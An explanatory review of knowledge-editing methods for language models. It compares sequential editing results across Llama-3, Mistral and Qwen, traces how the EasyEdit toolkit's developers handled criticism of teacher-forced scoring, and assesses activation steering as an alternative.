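Several recent methods are meant to keep working over long sequences of edits. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tested some of them with WILD after 3,000 ZsRE edits. The paper shares its lead author with *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Each cell below gives reliability, then the average score on five general tests, including MMLU and school mathematics.

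| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

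RLEdit is a relative of MEND whose editor network adapts as the model changes. LocFT-BF is Yang, Tang and colleagues' own method.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AlphaEdit* for sequential editing, and on Llama-3 it handles 3,000 edits with little general damage. It fails almost completely on the other two models, so testing it only on Llama-3 would be very misleading. The table also supports Anand's results, even though those used reduced statistics: AlphaEdit ruins Qwen, MEMIT ruins Mistral, and MEMIT leaves Qwen mostly working.

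Even on Llama-3, AlphaEdit has a limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that the model's general abilities collapsed after about 8,000 edits. Their remedy, REVIVE, is a filter that works on top of existing methods. It starts from the standard decomposition of a weight matrix into directions of different strength, and writes each edit in terms of the same directions:

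$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The values σᵢ, in descending order, give the strength of each direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that general abilities depend heavily on the strongest directions. When they rebuilt the matrices from only the top 5 percent by total strength, the model kept about 63 percent of its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. REVIVE therefore protects the first *k* directions, which make up 10 percent of the total strength, by setting αᵢⱼ to zero whenever *i* or *j* is at most *k* and leaving the rest of the edit unchanged.

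With REVIVE, the edited versions of Llama-3 kept an average of 86 percent of their general performance after 10,000 edits. That figure comes from GLUE, so the problems with scoring edits don't affect it. The claim that the edits themselves still work after up to 20,000 edits is weaker. On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT without REVIVE scores 0.08 percent on ZsRE but 62.3 percent on CounterFact, so even a ruined model can apparently score above 50 percent on CounterFact.

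On ZsRE, which is scored by whether the model's top prediction is right, MEMIT with REVIVE reaches 83.5 percent. But the unedited model already gets 35.7 percent, which looks like the partial credit that Huang and colleagues' figures showed for the older scoring. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try the newer evaluation measures. Their evidence that REVIVE prevents collapse is good, but it doesn't show how often the edited models would write the right answer.

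Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, claim far more: 2 million edits. For each fact, UltraEdit records the model's internal state and the direction in which training would push the weights. It rescales both using running averages over all edits so far, then calculates the change for a whole batch in one step:

$$\Delta\theta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V$$

Here *H* contains the internal states, *V* contains the desired changes, and the identity matrix *I* keeps the update small. The rescaling is essential. When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the averages, the success rate after 20,000 edits fell from 84.5 to 1.1 percent.

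After 2 million edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 83.5 percent on a measure that Gu and colleagues call Exact Match and take from earlier work, including AlphaEdit. This was the only measure they used at that scale. They used a WILD-style judge only on ZsRE, because of the cost, and found almost no loss of general abilities when they tested them after 20,000 edits.

That measure seems generous. On ZsRE with the same model, Gu and colleagues report 90.1 percent after 20,000 edits, while Yang, Tang and colleagues measured 34.9 percent under WILD after only 3,000. Different settings may explain part of the gap, and each group was promoting its own method. The two groups agree that UltraEdit does little damage to general abilities in the first few thousand edits, but Yang, Tang and colleagues found that these abilities fell sharply beyond 20,000.

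### Was fine-tuning an unfairly weak baseline?

LocFT-BF, which has the best reliability in the table, is ordinary fine-tuning applied to one chosen part of the model. Fine-tuning normally goes through the whole set of examples several times, but editing researchers had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that this procedure, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused much of the forgetting.

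To test this, they ran FT-M on 1,000 ZsRE facts both ways and changed nothing else. The normal procedure, which goes through the whole set repeatedly, raised reliability under WILD from 75.3 to 99.7 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1 to 100 percent on Mistral-7B. They also tracked five groups of 200 facts during training. All five improved together under the normal procedure, whereas under the old one each group started well and declined as later groups were trained.

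This didn't fix the general damage. Llama-3 edited with FT-M still averaged only 39.3 on the general tests, compared with 57.3 before editing. Training on several facts at once, as normal fine-tuning does, and choosing a better place to edit both helped. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama-3 and found that almost any could store the new facts, but changing a single small component in a late layer usually did the least harm.

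The resulting method also works at a larger scale. After 100,000 ZsRE edits on a model with 72 billion parameters, reliability was 99.8 percent and the general average was 62.5, down from 64.8. The score on reworded questions was lower, at 57.6 percent. These results suggest that better training can fix much of the stopping problem from the single-edit tests.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods, though. LocFT-BF processes every fact again on each pass, while a truly sequential method processes each fact once and has to preserve it through later edits. Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one. A model's owner can add new facts to the full list and train again, either immediately or after collecting a small batch.

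That is reasonable for a weekly update but too slow to repeat for every correction, since training on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours at the 0.27 seconds per edit they measured on Llama-3. The owner must also keep a complete list of the edited facts, and a retrieval system could use the same list without changing the model.

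## What did the group change in response?

On 4 March 2025, the month after "The Mirage of Model Editing" appeared, EasyEdit's developers added the paper's evaluation to the toolkit. Wanli Yang, the paper's first author, contributed the code. But the developers kept the old scoring, which still seems to be the default, and the README still shows results from it.

Some of the group's other changes came before the critique, so they can't be responses to it. All the dates below except the critique's come from EasyEdit's change log.

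| Date | Change | Effect on how factual edits are scored |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 19 November 2024 | corrections to the KnowEdit results | same scoring, mostly higher scores |
| 3 January 2025 | a language model as judge for CKnowEdit, a Chinese dataset | new scoring for that dataset |
| February 2025 | *Yang and colleagues publish their critique* | |
| 4 March 2025 | the critics' evaluation | an optional second way of scoring |
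| 3 April 2025 | EasyEdit2, a framework for steering models | none |
| 15 May 2025 | blog post on the state of knowledge editing | none |
| 7 June 2025 | UltraEdit, a method for very long sequences of edits | none |
| 24 July 2025 | AKEW, LEME and UNKE, three datasets of longer texts | new test material |
| 2 October 2025 | SimIE, a framework for making older methods work over long sequences | none |
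| 4 March 2026 | SteerEval, a benchmark for steering | none |
| 8 July 2026 | major upgrade for newer models and software | none announced |

The toolkit also supports WikiBigEdit, the dataset of half a million Wikidata updates.

### What had the group already changed?

Chen's group was studying the side effects of editing before outsiders criticized the scoring. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested for two of them in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (ICLR 2024). One is knowledge conflict, where edits that contradict each other leave the model inconsistent. For example, one edit might make Ann the wife of Bob, and a later one might make Bob the husband of Carol. The other is knowledge distortion, where changing the weights to store one fact damages related knowledge the model already had. Both concern an edit's effects on the rest of the model, whereas Yang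 and colleagues later asked the more basic question of whether the edit had worked at all.

The group had also used a language model to judge free text before. The June 2024 copy of EasyEdit's README describes personality editing, which changes a model's opinions on a topic. One of the task's measures uses GPT-4 to assess the edited model's text. The toolkit still compared tokens for factual edits.

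The developers corrected published scores when they found errors. In early 2024, EasyEdit's README listed portability on ZsRE as 0.07 for FT-L, 0.14 for MEND and 10.46 for ROME. By June the figures were 51.03, 56.95 and 57.47, while reliability, generalization and locality were unchanged. The earlier scores were probably low because the code mishandled a special token in Llama's tokenizer. The new figures look like the partial credit an unedited model would get, so the correction didn't provide good evidence that edited models could reason with new facts.

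The November 2024 corrections to KnowEdit were larger. A user had helped the developers fix one bug in the results, and they then fixed errors affecting ROME and MEMIT and improved their settings for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA fine-tuning that decides how much capacity to give each part of the model. These are some of the edit success scores in the June 2024 README and in the copy from September 2026:

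| Dataset and method | June 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent, AdaLoRA | 65.61 | 100.00 |
| WikiData recent, ROME | 85.08 | 97.18 |
| WikiData recent, MEMIT | 85.32 | 97.05 |
| ZsRE, AdaLoRA | 69.86 | 100.00 |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 83.07 | 95.37 |
| WikiData counterfact, ROME | 83.21 | 98.57 |

The four factual datasets and eight methods give 32 edit success scores. In June 2024, 10 of them were 95 or higher, compared with 22 in the later copy, partly because FT-M has replaced a weaker form of fine-tuning in the last column. The fixes may well have been right, since a bug in ROME's code would make ROME look worse than it is. But they did not change the scoring rule, so the published results had moved even closer to perfect three months before the critique.

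### A judge for Chinese answers

*CKnowEdit* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was a bigger departure. It contains 1,854 questions about Chinese poetry, idioms, pronunciation, history, geography and logic puzzles, all of which the model Qwen-7B-Chat had answered wrongly. Many of the correct answers are explanations, which it makes little sense to compare token by token.

They dropped teacher forcing and let the edited models write freely. GPT-4o then receives the question, the model's response and a reference answer, and scores from 1 to 10 how well the response matches the reference. Fang and colleagues rejected ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap, because it depends too much on length, so a good long answer can score badly against a short reference.

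AdaLoRA had the highest edit success in over 70 percent of the comparisons, ahead of AlphaEdit and FT-M. Fang and colleagues say this contrasts with the group's earlier findings in KnowEdit. They argue that methods like ROME overwrite one fact precisely, which suits a teacher-forced test but disrupts the model's ability to write coherent text. The outside critics found something similar. However, AdaLoRA already scores 100 on all four factual datasets in the corrected KnowEdit table, so the new scoring may not explain its lead.

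The judge fixes the teacher-forcing problem but still gives partial credit. An average of 6 out of 10 could mean that most answers were roughly right, or that some were perfect and others useless. WILD's judge marks each answer right or wrong, so its average is the share of correct answers. The scale is also a little unclear. Fang and colleagues report that nearly all portability scores for ancient poetry were below 1, which shouldn't be possible if 1 is the lowest mark.

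### Did the new evaluation replace the old one?

The developers added the critics' evaluation to "the original token-level teacher-forcing paradigm" and wrote in the change log that it "better aligns with real-world requirements". So they accept the main point of the critique, at least about realism.

However, users have to run a separate script to get the new scores. The toolkit's ordinary editing command returns the four usual scores, and ZJUNLP's documentation describes the old token-by-token method for reliability and generalization. The documentation is undated, but the September 2026 README still describes the same command and four scores, along with a token-by-token calculation of locality. A researcher who follows the standard instructions will therefore almost certainly get teacher-forced results.

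There are practical reasons to keep the old scoring as the default. It is fast, needs no paid judge, and gives numbers that researchers can compare with earlier papers. But a default matters more in a popular toolkit than in one lab's code, and EasyEdit had 2,182 GitHub stars by April 2025, according to ecosyste.ms.

The published results don't reflect the critiques either. The README's main ZsRE table is identical in June 2024 and September 2026, and the KnowEdit table has changed only through the corrections described above. Neither table includes a score from WILD, and the developers haven't added a warning that free generation gives much lower scores. A newcomer in September 2026 would still see FT-M at 99.98 on ZsRE, and would learn that anyone had disputed such scores only by finding a line in the list of old news.

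The later README explains how the toolkit calculates locality, which the June 2024 copy doesn't. Both copies contain the same to-do list, which includes a "comprehensive evaluation suite" for the next version.

The datasets added in July 2025, AKEW, LEME and UNKE, address a different weakness. KnowEdit's factual questions mostly have answers of a few words, while the new datasets contain longer, unstructured texts, which make it harder for a method to succeed by memorizing a name. They don't settle how to score the output, though. A teacher-forced test can also be run on a paragraph, and it might give even more partial credit there because so much of a paragraph is predictable from the words before it.

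### What have the researchers said?

The frankest statement is in "Reflection on Knowledge Editing: Charting the Next Steps", a blog post that the project released in May 2025. Yao, Chen and colleagues wrote the post, and all of them are listed at American universities or the National University of Singapore. Chen is Canyu Chen of Northwestern University, who had also worked on HalluEditBench, not Huajun Chen. The writers aren't complete outsiders, since Yunzhi Yao, Shumin Deng and Jia-Chen Gu also co-wrote the KnowEdit paper with Zhang and colleagues.

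In the post, which they describe as a progress report, Yao and colleagues criticize both the benchmarks and the measures the field relies on. They note that AlphaEdit reached 91.13 percent on reworded questions after sequential editing of Llama-3-8B, yet what the edited model writes in realistic use "remains unsatisfactory". For example, after an edit to update a company's chief executive, a model may name the right person when asked "Who is the CEO of X?" but return to the old answer, or give a confused one, when the same fact comes up in a story or as one step in a longer question.

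They give no figure for realistic use to compare with the 91.13. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* provides a rough one, reporting 64.5 percent reliability for AlphaEdit under WILD after 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The blog's complaint about indirect questions also goes beyond the Mirage paper, because a model could pass WILD by answering the direct question and still fail in the way Yao and colleagues describe.

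A sentence in the current version of the CKnowEdit paper comes closer to an acknowledgement from Zhejiang. It refers to a "recent study (Yang et al., 2025)", probably the Mirage paper, that found specific inadequacies in traditional evaluation. Fang and colleagues must have added the sentence after adopting their judge, so it supports a choice they had already made.

Huajun Chen co-authored the CKnowEdit paper. Neither the change log nor the papers discussed here contain a personal statement from him about the critique, so the evidence for his group's response comes from its code and joint papers.

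### Is the move to steering a response?

EasyEdit2 came out a month after the toolkit adopted the new evaluation, and it doesn't change a model's weights. The paper doesn't support reading this as a retreat from editing.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, describe a toolkit for steering, which means changing a model's behavior while it runs. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. Another is to change the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. One of the main methods, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts with pairs of examples that do and don't show the desired behavior, such as a cheerful and a gloomy reply. It takes the average difference between the model's activations *h* on the two kinds of example, and adds some multiple of that difference whenever the model runs:

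$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\big], \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The user can raise or lower the strength α, or set it to zero to restore the original model. Xu and colleagues write that the first EasyEdit, by contrast, permanently alters the model and makes changes of a fixed size. They say they built the new toolkit to keep the underlying model intact, make control adjustable, and bring scattered steering methods into one framework. The first reason overlaps with the critics' concerns, since permanent side effects are a known problem of editing. But their paper doesn't cite the Mirage paper, and it cites a March 2025 paper by He, Song and Sun that argues against model editing only in passing, for applications such as factuality and sentiment.

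EasyEdit2 scores text the model writes itself, using fixed rules, trained classifiers or a language model as judge. In the main experiments, one classifier measured toxicity and another whether the output was positive. On Gemma-2-9B, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the share of outputs below the toxicity limit from 58.3 to 64.7 percent and the share of positive outputs from 59.4 to 72.8 percent. These gains are modest, and the resulting scores are well below the near-perfect ones for editing. The paper reports no success rate for changing facts, only one example in which steering changes the model's answer about the current US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

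SteerEval continues this line of work. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built 7,560 examples covering personality, sentiment and language style, at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the first level might ask for enthusiasm, the second for a celebratory tone, and the third for the word "hooray". The models write freely, and GPT-4.1-mini gives each response three marks from 0 to 4: *C* for showing the intended concept, *I* for following the user's instruction and *F* for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

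$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

This lowers the score when any one of the three marks is low. A response with marks of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2, whereas the ordinary average would be 3. Scoring this way is a sensible guard against methods that force in the desired concept and ruin everything else, though Xu and colleagues warn that their judge may be biased. They don't discuss the critique of knowledge editing in the main text.

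The results are still relevant to whether steering could replace editing. These are the overall sentiment scores on Gemma-2-9B. DiffMean calculates its steering vector much as the formula above does, and RePS trains its vector.

| Method | Level 1: general sentiment | Level 3: a specific word |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| DiffMean | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 1.64 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 3.18 | 2.99 |

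In SteerEval, changing a model's activations works about as well as prompting when the goal is a general mood, but much worse when the goal is a specific word. Prompting does best on the specific word, as it did in He and colleagues' tests of factual edits. A factual edit is more like the specific-word task, because the model has to produce a particular name or date. SteerEval doesn't test facts, so its results are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that activation steering in its present form would be a poor substitute for editing facts.
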